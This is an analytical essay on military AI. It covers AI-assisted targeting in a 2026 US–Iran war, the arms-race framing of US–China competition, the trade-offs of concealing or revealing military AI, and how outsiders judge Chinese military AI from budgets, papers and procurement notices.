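The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* include more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. These are the government's own counts of what American forces hit, and they don't measure what Iran lost.

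Maven helped choose the targets. Press reports summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* say that the system, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called Maven's exact use unclear, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on its performance. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 13,000 targets came from the software, or how many were already on planners' lists before the war.

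CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and, in this war, a capable ally. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. If software speed had been the limit, the pace should have stayed near 1,000, so something else was probably limiting it.

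The closest thing to a measured result comes from American exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The saving in labour is huge, even though no enemy was trying to deceive the 20 people and some of the gain must come from two decades of ordinary progress in computers and communications.

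Other figures are claims by interested parties. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, said intelligence now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Conley's claim is more believable because it concerns one specific task, but neither officer published data. Palantir, which sells the system, claimed that this was the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

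Iran adapted without matching the American technology. Its leaders had about eight months to apply what they had learned from a 12-day war with Israel and the United States in June 2025. According to Western intelligence assessments reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*, they spread missile launchers across the country, moved them between sites and planned how to replace senior commanders. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* also describes decoys, underground facilities and rapid repairs. American assessments cited in RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* reportedly suggested that Iran could still field up to 70 percent of its pre-war mobile launchers.

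Defense Secretary Hegseth preferred to count ballistic missile attacks on American forces. According to KQ2, he said on 19 March that they had fallen by 90 percent. The fall might mean that Iran had lost its launchers or that it was saving its missiles.

O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November, American intelligence still estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Officials quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) had low confidence in that estimate, and Iran may have built some of the missiles since the spring. Iran was also still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory.

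It is just as hard to decide which failures to blame on AI. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings or over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But a human planner using the same outdated records could have made the same mistake, only more slowly. Shabibi's study of early Maven use in Somalia found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, but the study could not isolate the software's effect because the number of strikes that used it is classified.

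The Iran war supports the fairly narrow claim that AI lets a small staff process many targets quickly. It also suggests that a rival can blunt the technology without copying it, since Iran used mostly old methods. Larger states could use them too.

### Does "arms race" fit?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre tests the term "arms race" against a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. The definition requires two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and as high as 25 percent.

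Scharre accepts that the United States and China are rivals of this kind, but argues that military spending on AI is too low for an arms race. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research in the American defence budget for 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent. He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and quotes Roff's complaint that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* similarly argues that the leading AI companies are pursuing profit rather than building weapons.

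Elsa Kania disagrees more mildly. In CNAS's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), she writes that there is "clearly" military competition among the United States, China and Russia but, as her title suggests, she thinks the term "arms race" leaves too much out.

American officials have since spoken freely of a race. Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth as saying that "military AI is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". The White House's AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance". These statements show how officials want others to see the competition, and perhaps how they see it themselves. But the statements are weak evidence of an arms race in Wallace's sense, partly because politicians and lobbyists also cite the race with China to argue against regulating AI companies at home.

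The budget is better evidence. The $54.6 billion requested for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group in 2027 would be 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion total. This is several times the share Scharre cited, but the new figure covers drone spending of all kinds, while the old one covered only AI research. A further $2.3 billion would go to Maven and a related network. AI spending has almost certainly grown quickly, but these figures can't reliably show how fast.

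Wallace's threshold, however, applies to total military spending, and the requested American increase easily exceeds it. The previous year's budget was about $1 trillion, so the total would grow by about half, or by roughly 15 percent without the $350 billion that depends on reconciliation. One year's request is not a sustained trend, but if Congress approves it, the United States could meet Wallace's growth test even though AI accounts for only a small part of the increase.

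China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. The published budget has no separate figure for AI, and foreign analysts generally believe actual military spending is higher than the announced total.

The United States and China react to each other. Chinese writers used the Third Offset to argue for catching up, and Hicks justified Replicator by pointing to the size of China's forces. But the boom in commercial AI, lobbying by suppliers and the demand for drones prompted by the war in Ukraine would have raised spending anyway, and budget figures cannot show how much of the increase is due to the rivalry.

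Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, but he says it could become an arms race in the biologists' sense, in which predator and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains. Militaries that automate only to keep up with each other's speed would fit this description regardless of how much they spent. Under Wallace's stricter definition, the rivalry is present and the reaction is at least partly documented, but nobody outside the Chinese government can check whether military AI spending is growing abnormally fast on both sides at once, as the definition also requires.

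## Why do states hide some military AI and display the rest?

A government that believes it has a lead in military AI must decide how much of that lead to show. A rival has to know about a weapon to be frightened by it, but a rival that also knows how the weapon works can look for a way to defeat it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between political advantage in peacetime and effectiveness in war. Its main evidence is about tracking submarines in the Cold War, so the reasoning needs some adjustment to apply to software.

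### The cost of showing a secret weapon

A clandestine capability loses much of its value once a rival knows enough to counter it, whereas most weapons, such as a new tank, still work after the enemy learns about them. Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) gives the example of alleged American efforts to use cyber and electronic attacks to stop North Korean missiles before launch. Such attacks depend on particular flaws, which North Korean engineers could repair if they knew about them.

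The United States could announce that it can stop North Korea's missiles without explaining how. North Korea would have little reason to believe this, since a government that was bluffing could make the same announcement. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it would also give North Korean engineers something to study.

Secrecy can also be dangerous, because an adversary has no reason to be careful about a weapon it doesn't know exists. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American forces tried to signal to a Soviet submarine, B-59, with depth charges and grenades. According to a paper from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, the Americans did not know that the submarine carried nuclear weapons, because the Soviet military had loaded them in strict secrecy. A senior officer on board persuaded the captain to stand down.

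Green and Long argue that whether a state hides or reveals a capability depends on the capability's uniqueness (whether the state has another way to do the same job) and the rival's responsiveness (how quickly it can find and field a countermeasure). States should be more willing to reveal a capability they could replace, especially to a rival that reacts slowly.

In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence force was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its procedures and encryption. CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces, was the opposite case. It would have been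 very valuable in a war, and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret.

In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and hid this for fear that the Soviet Union would build quieter ones. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover even part of the capability. Changes in technology also affected where the submarines patrolled. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that early Soviet submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast because their missiles had a short range. Later missiles let them stay near home, protected by Soviet ships and aircraft, and improvements in Western tracking gave the Soviet Union another reason to keep them there.

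According to its abstract, *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that this history confirms the predictions. The submarine case does show that disclosure can be damaging. But the account of CANOPY WING relies on East German intelligence sources, and historians can only study secrets that have come out. If the best-kept ones are still hidden, the record will make disclosure look more common than it is.

David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the article in the same journal. Their exchange with Green and Long, *Correspondence* (2020), is about "technological diffusion risks", the risks of a technology spreading to other countries. Diffusion matters when a state decides whether to hide or display a weapon, because a rival may copy the weapon instead of countering it. A copy gives the rival the same weapon and perhaps something to sell to others, whereas a countermeasure only removes the owner's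 advantage. Copying is a serious problem for AI, as the quick imitation of OpenAI's first reasoning model showed.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Let *G* be the deterrent gain from revealing a capability, *p* the chance of war, *V* the capability's value in a war, and *d* the share of that value lost to countermeasures. Revealing pays if

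*G* > *p* × *V* × *d*

Suppose a military capability is worth 100 to a state in a war, and showing it beforehand would lose 60 percent of that value. If the chance of war is 5 percent, the state must gain more than 0.05 × 100 × 0.6 = 3 from showing it to come out ahead. If the chance of war is 30 percent, that threshold rises to 18. A state that expects to fight soon therefore needs a much larger gain to justify showing what it has.

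This assumes that the rival has time to respond. Suppose the crisis will end within a month and the countermeasure is a new radar network that takes ten years to build. Then the rival might recover only 5 percent of the value, and the threshold falls to 1.5 even though war is more likely. If the countermeasure is a software update or a new way to paint vehicles, a month may be enough, and the threshold stays near 18.

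The rival might also discover the secret on its own. If its spies have an even chance of doing so before a war, revealing the capability gives away only half as much, so each threshold is halved.

No government can estimate these numbers with confidence. The deterrent gain is especially hard to estimate because it includes any reduction in the chance of war, and nobody can observe the wars that a disclosure prevented.

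### Disclosure to make a rival spend

Governments also reveal weapons to influence how a rival spends its money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) suggests asking how important the rival would consider the capability, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how quickly and at what cost the rival could respond, and how easily the state revealing the capability could move on to something better.

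Stealth aircraft are his most detailed case. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced in August 1980 that the United States was developing stealth technology, partly to answer criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 stealth aircraft became operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not show it to the public until November 1988. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used it against Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held back because he did not want to reveal it.

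For most of the decade, the Soviet Union knew that stealth existed but not exactly how it worked. According to Green and Long, the United States alledgedly used a list of what Soviet spies were looking for to feed them false technical information. In 1988, the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. This is perhaps the best example of a state getting some of the benefits of disclosure without all of the drawbacks.

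Mahnken reports that after the F-117 entered service, the Soviet Union increased its air-defence budget by 8 percent a year. It is hard to credit this to a disclosure strategy, because Soviet leaders had spent heavily on air defence for decades and the increase began while the F-117 was still officially secret. Brown's announcement and the many press reports may have contributed to the increase, but Brown also had an election to consider when he made the announcement.

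Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the price of the B-2 stealth bomber, for which the Air Force ranked security above performance, schedule and cost. Secrecy can also leave soldiers unprepared. In the 1860s, France developed an early machine gun, the *mitrailleuse*, so secretly that its army had little chance to learn how to use it, and the gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

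Some displays are bluffs. In 1955, the Soviet Air Force flew its few Bison bombers over a parade in a way that made the fleet look much larger. The United States tried a similar deception in its Homing Overlay missile defence tests of 1983 and 1984, in which an interceptor was supposed to hit a missile warhead in flight. The testers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a miss would look like a hit, but in the first three tests it missed by too much. For the fourth, they left out the explosives and illuminated the target so that the interceptor's infrared sensors could find it more easily, and officials reported a success.

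The Pentagon gave up the deception partly because it was hard to manage and partly because discovery would have damaged America's reputation for advanced technology. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but President Reagan's speeches and America's general lead in electronics would have worried them even without a rigged test.

China long concealed new weapons to avoid provoking a concerted response, but it has begun to display more of them. At a 2015 parade it showed two missiles that threaten American carriers and the bases on Guam. Its 2019 parade included drones it had not disclosed before.

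### Crises and deliberate uncertainty

Jensen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that revealing a secret can be rational even in a crisis, when war is more likely. Their team at CSIS, a Washington think tank, built a mathematical model of two states, an aggressor and a defender. Neither knows the other's full strength, and both would rather get what they want without a war.

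In the model, a much stronger state can reveal a weapon to show a rival that the gap in strength is wider than the rival believes, instead of taking a more dangerous step such as sending more warships. If the two states are about equal and one side's leaders are gambling, the other can reveal a weapon to remind them of the risk. In a standoff over Taiwan, for example, the United States might demonstrate a new technology while keeping its aircraft carriers further away. A state whose army has performed badly in another war can also show off a new weapon to compensate, as Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to do after its setbacks in Ukraine.

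All of this depends on the rival noticing the signal and interpreting it correctly. In the model, the rival could interpret it in several ways, since a state may unveil a weapon because it is strong or because it has just been embarrassed on the battlefield. Leaders who provoke a crisis for domestic reasons may not care about a new estimate of the military balance. Mahnken doubts that unveiling a weapon during a crisis would override the political motives behind the crisis, and thinks disclosure in peacetime is more effective.

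The political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori argue that states may choose to keep rivals uncertain about their strength. Suppose a small country can afford a strong drone force in some years but not in others. If it published its strength every year, a hostile neighbour would make its demands in the weak years, whereas publishing nothing forces the neighbour to be careful all the time. The country must stay silent in the strong years too, because otherwise its silence would show that it was weak. But the neighbour may then guess wrong and attack in a strong year.

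Mixing silence and disclosure can have a similar effect. Mahnken points out that a state with a record of hiding weapons and later unveiling them may get a reputation for having more still hidden. A rival would then be cautious about any weapon it imagines the state has, even one that does not exist.

### What changes when the capability is software

If a rival got a copy of the software that searches drone video for missile launchers, its engineers could photograph a launcher under different nets and paint patterns, run the pictures through the software and keep whatever stopped it from listing the launcher. They could repeat this thousands of times in a laboratory. Even without a copy, knowing which sensors the software relies on would help them. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, warns that too much openness could also help an attacker interfere with a system or "poison" its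 data by slipping misleading examples into the material it learns from.

The training data can also reveal its source. If it includes close-up pictures of a launcher inside its garage, the rival will realise that someone has had a camera in there. An intelligence agency may therefore want to classify even a model with ordinary performance, to protect the source of the pictures.

States also worry about theft. A model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, fit in a computer file. Someone who steals that file has the trained model, whereas someone who steals the plans of a stealth bomber still needs an aircraft industry to build it. The stolen model does need suitable computers, and it may work badly with different sensors.

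Many military AI systems would quickly lose much of their value if a rival learned the details, which favours secrecy. The loss may be temporary, because the owner can retrain software much faster than it can design a new aircraft, but the owner first has to notice that something is wrong. A rival that finds a camouflage pattern that fools the software has no reason to use it before a war, so the owner may go on believing that the software works.

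Because of this, a state would ideally show what its AI can do and hide how it does it. Holmes recommends this for weapons in general. A navy can prove it has a long-range anti-ship missile by hitting a distant target ship, while keeping the technical data about the missile and its sensors secret. This is harder with AI. A video of a drone hitting a moving lorry does not show whether software or a remote pilot chose the lorry, or whether the drone would have found it in fog.

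The state also chooses which videos to publish. A system that finds its target only half the time will succeed in three straight trials about one time in eight. If the state runs eight sets of three trials and publishes only the best set, the system may look just like a much better one. The rival would learn more from a test under conditions it chose, such as decoys, jamming and bad weather. But such a test would also reveal when the software fails, so even a state with excellent software has reason to refuse.

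Drones are much easier to display than their software. A foreign satellite operator can count 500 of them on an airfield, but the count gives little help to an enemy who wants to fool the software. Replicator's announced goal was similarly easy to understand but did not reveal how well the systems would recognise a target.

Visible hardware can mislead even when it is real. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships looked formidable because missiles, guns and antennae crowded their upper decks. American ships carried superior missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive. Software is never visible, so a parade of drones with poor software could impress foreign observers more than a smaller force with good software.

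A weak state can show its drones, claim that they are fully autonomous and cite secrecy when someone asks for evidence. A strong state may do the same because it has real capabilities to protect. Mahnken suggests that the United States could disclose advances in autonomy to provoke a costly response, or hint at breakthroughs that may not exist. He also wants American analysts to be sceptical of Chinese and Russian capabilities that look too good to be true.

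### Opacity that is not aimed at a rival

Much of the secrecy around military AI has little to do with strategy, because officials often decide what to classify by following standard procedures. Mahnken notes that the risks of disclosure tend to count for more than its hypothetical benefits. Officials may lose their jobs for releasing something harmful, but will probably face no consequences for withholding something harmless.

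Classification can hide a capability from the people who must plan with it. The United States protects its most sensitive projects in "special access programs", which only listed individuals may know about. Green and Long write that even players in classified war games often cannot learn what such a capability does and have to trust that it will work. One American war-gamer called this "magic pixie dust". Very few people have access to all the programmes of both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and they are usually too busy to consider what the country should reveal.

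Companies also keep secrets. A firm that sells the same model to banks and armies has commercial reasons to withhold its weights, training data and methods, and may not share all of these even with the military. The terms of sale can be unclear too. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* notes that the government has not disclosed how much it is paying. Whatever the reason, foreign analysts lose one of the usual clues to the size of a programme.

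Governments may also fear criticism at home or legal trouble abroad. After journalists reported that the Israeli military was using AI to generate targets in Gaza, Israel said that it did not let AI select targets without human involvement. According to Marijan, it gave little information about how the systems worked, and its assurances did not satisfy critics. Outsiders cannot tell whether Israel was protecting its methods from Hamas, avoiding legal scrutiny or both. Members of Congress had a similar suspicion in the 1980s, when they worried that the Pentagon was using secrecy to shield the B-2 from scrutiny. The Air Force responded in 1986 by publishing the programme's overall cost.

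### What the Pentagon knew about its own AI

A government may also lack the information that others want from it. In December 2020 Congress told the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to list all the department's AI activities. The resulting list, from April 2021, contained 685 projects and budget accounts that included AI work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the list in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

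Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) lists 215 projects for the Navy, 80 for the Air Force, 33 for the Marine Corps and about 125 for other defence organisations. The remaining 230 or so are presumably the Army's. Only about 39 of the Navy's projects had procurement funding, the money for buying finished equipment.

The inventory left out all classified AI. It also left out activities paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, because the Pentagon had not fully converted the relevant budget documents to a machine-readable format. According to GAO, the number of missing activities could not be estimated, so even someone with the whole inventory would not have known how much AI the American military had.

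The Pentagon also had trouble deciding what to count. AI is usually part of another system, such as a radar or a maintenance database, and had no budget line of its own. GAO surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent definition of AI or method for tracking it. The centre sorted the projects into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling", following a recommendation from a national commission. GAO's public report omits the specific definitions because the Pentagon considered them sensitive, so outside readers cannot tell exactly what the 685 entries have in common.

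This makes spending figures hard to interpret. The Pentagon requested $841 million for AI in 2021, and GAO warned that this was not the total. Bloomberg Government's count for the previous year was much higher, at about $5 billion, probably mostly because it included more.

GAO made seven recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. By April 2026, GAO listed six as implemented. One of the six called for a high-level plan for preparing the inventory and its budget data. The Pentagon gave the White House budget office such a plan after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. GAO closed the recommendation because the plan had dates and milestones, which does not establish that the inventory is now complete. Another of the six called for common terminology, and the Pentagon issued definitions in September 2023.

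The remaining open recommendation was for guidance on which parts of the department are responsible for what in AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the successor to the centre that made the inventory, received a charter in November 2024, but by August 2025 it had not published the directive meant to define everyone's roles. That month the Pentagon reorganised the office and ordered changes to the charter.

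The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense and is now part of the department's research and engineering branch. Some analysts feared the move would bury its work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, one of the office's senior officials, said it could now move faster. MeriTalk reports that GAO also found the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, so the Pentagon could not say which positions require people with AI skills.

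## What can outsiders learn about AI in conventional forces?

The Pentagon's list of its own AI projects was incomplete, but most governments publish nothing like it. Foreign analysts have to work from contracts, research papers, parades, wreckage and leaks. They want to know whether a military wants a system (intent), whether it has paid for the system (purchase), whether ordinary units use it in their regular work (fielding), and how well it works, ideally against an enemy trying to defeat it (performance). Public evidence is plentiful for intent but very scarce for performance.

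### Budgets, papers and patents

Government budgets reveal little about AI, which rarely has a line of its own. China does not publish detailed costs even for ordinary weapons, so outsiders have to estimate them. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, put Chinese spending on military equipment in 2024 at $158 billion, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Other researchers think this figure is inflated because it relies on purchasing power parity, which converts prices according to what money buys in each country instead of the exchange rate, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). If analysts cannot agree on what China spends on ships and aircraft, they have little hope of working out its AI spending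 from the total.

Technical papers show what researchers are working on. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defence work. This is good evidence that Chinese laboratories are using the technique, but it does not show that any military unit has received the resulting systems. Patents are weaker evidence than papers with experiments, because an applicant can patent an idea without building it.

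Authors also choose their own tests. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, summarises a paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Its authors claimed that DeepSeek's design used about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems, with equal accuracy. Other Chinese military researchers complained that tests used small samples and that a model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. These complaints probably deserve more weight than the praise, because military engineers gain little by publicising the faults of a technology their leaders favour.

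### Parades, wreckage and disputes

Parades and arms exhibitions show that some hardware exists and that the government wants foreigners to see it. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Beijing's parade in September 2025 focused on ground, underwater and aerial drones and on autonomous combat aircraft designed to accompany piloted jets. Such displays don't show whether the AI works, because a drone carried on a lorry doesn't have to recognise anything.

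Video demonstrations are only slightly better evidence. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company, claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 of its drones. Its engineers told state television in 2026 that the drones could finish a mission together without any signal. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) gives the claim some credibility because Chinese civilian companies have made similar claims, but this support is weak because those companies also have products to sell. An independent test with jamming would be much more persuasive.

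Equipment captured in battle is the best physical evidence that a military has fielded a system. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. The drone contained a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor, a chip for running AI models on board. A drone that only flies to fixed coordinates would not need such a chip. Outsiders can't tell from the hardware how often the software picks the right target, or how many of these drones Russia has. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising foreign parts in Russian weapons, because it wants tighter sanctions.

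Leaks can show how soldiers use a system day to day, which official statements seldom do. But the people who leak have usually seen only part of the system, and they often have a strong opinion about it. Outsiders can rarely check their accounts against documents.

Disputes between governments and AI companies sometimes reveal facts that neither side had planned to announce. In 2018, a protest by Google employees drew public attention to Project Maven. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 revealed that Claude was the only large language model in the Maven Smart System, and which two uses the company refused to allow. This gave outsiders unusually good evidence that the model was in military use, but Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons does not show that the Pentagon had one running on Claude. Officials may have wanted to keep the option open, or they may have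 objected to a supplier setting any conditions. Outsiders also learn mostly about the companies that object, since a supplier that accepts every term has little reason to discuss them publicly.

### What Chinese procurement records contain

Much of the open research on Chinese military AI relies on procurement notices. A request for proposals describes what a unit wants to buy, while an award notice names the winning supplier and is evidence of a purchase. The largest studies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

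In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set of documents using keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals. This first study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies.

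PLA units asked for software to identify submarines from sonar data, work out satellite orbits, and predict social unrest from news and social media. One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. The researchers saw a persistent interest in countering American strengths at sea and in space. They also suggest that the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement.

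Most of the requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They conclude that much of this buying is experimental, and that the PLA advertises openly to reach commercial companies that have not worked for it before. The sample therefore probably overrepresents what an ordinary software company could build in a few months, and it includes no classified projects.

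The total of 9,000 is also not a count of AI weapons, because the researchers classified a request as AI-related if it might involve developing or using AI, including chips and data collection. The requests about space were short, and it was often unclear whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor is meant to detect. The researchers included doubtful cases like these, and they sensibly chose not to count requests by military task.

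An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related purchases from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. CBS News cites an older CSET estimate that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The older figure is an estimate for the whole PLA, while the newer one includes only the prices that the PLA chose to publish, so the difference doesn't show that spending fell.

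At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Still, state-owned companies and defence-linked institutes, the traditional suppliers, made up 11 of the 15 biggest suppliers. Some of the apparently private companies surely have state ties they do not mention on their websites. South China Morning Post's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* cites a drone maker in Chengdu that sold the PLA a full combat system, and a leading Beijing university that the PLA hired to improve coordination and targeting among drones.

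Counts of the PLA's AI tenders vary widely with the definition of AI. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records going back to 2020 for two Chinese words meaning roughly "smart" and "intelligence", and found 1,617 tenders. This kind of search misses a request for image-recognition software if the buyer used neither word. CSET used a much broader definition and found more than five times as many in only two years. *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's first study of this kind, relied on 343 AI contracts from more than 66,000 records. The differences between these counts are not evidence of growth.

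Researchers can also count how often procurement documents mention a single product. Jamestown Foundation found dozens of PLA procurement documents over about six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba, according to Taipei Times (2025). Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld's version of the story.

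### Records that disappear

The 9,000 requests are no longer online. Partly for that reason, and partly because the material is sensitive, Probasco and colleagues don't cite the individual documents they quote, but they invite readers with questions to contact them. Other researchers can't easily check whether a translation is fair or whether a striking request is typical.

Gaps in the data also make trends hard to measure. The 2025 study lacks a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so McFaul and colleagues compared only May to December of each year. Award notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although they report it as 16 percent. The increase could mean that the PLA bought more AI, that it published more of its contracts, or that more suppliers had begun to describe ordinary software as AI.

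If the number of public notices fell next year, outsiders could not tell whether the PLA was buying less or had moved its purchases to invitation-only tenders. If officials remove the most sensitive notices first, the remaining ones will make the programme look smaller and more harmless than it is. Outsiders still have some access, since in April 2026 CSET researchers were quoting PLA notices from 2025. But anyone without copies of the older notices now has to get them from people who saved them.

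### The Pentagon's own assessment

The Pentagon can use spies, satellites and intercepted messages as well as public records. It published its latest annual report on Chinese military power, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025), on 23 December 2025. The naval analyst Erickson notes in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025) that this edition concentrates on new developments and leaves out much of the usual background.

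The Pentagon report's passages on AI are fairly cautious. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes officials as writing that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the performance gap with the leading American language models in 2024. The officials also wrote that China kept investing in AI for drones, intelligence, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns, and that links between civilian and military research gave the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems".

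These passages describe opportunities to use AI, which does not show that it has been fielded, and they do not name a system in service or give an error rate. American intelligence may know more and have kept it secret to protect its sources. The Pentagon also uses the Chinese threat to justify its budget, so it likely has some incentive to overstate that threat. If anything, this makes the restrained wording more credible. However, the AI passages mostly describe 2024, and the field changes quickly, so they may be out of date.

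### From one notice to a working system

In August 2025, a PLA unit requested a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate foreign languages, extract key information, answer questions and write documents. The unit also wanted it to analyse flight paths and compare images. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite this as one of several requests for DeepSeek-based tools.

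The notice shows that somebody in a PLA unit was advertising for this system in August 2025 and considered a commercial Chinese model acceptable for military work. The combination of translation and flight-path analysis suggests that the buyer monitors foreign aircraft, but that is a guess. Separate, conventional software might analyze the flight paths, with DeepSeek only writing up the results. Nothing in the description suggests that the system would control a weapon.

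To conclude that a working system is in service, an analyst would need to find several more things:

- An award notice with a supplier and a price would show that the unit went ahead with the purchase.
- A record of final payment or acceptance would show that the supplier delivered something.
- Contracts for maintenance, upgrades or user training, or orders from other units, would suggest that people use it.
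- Test results on foreign-language material and aircraft tracks that the supplier had not seen before would show how well it works.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of such requests lead to a contract, 60 percent of the contracts produce a delivery, and half of the delivered systems enter regular use. Then 100 requests would yield 21 systems in use (100 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). An analyst who treated every request as a system would count almost five times as many systems as were in use.

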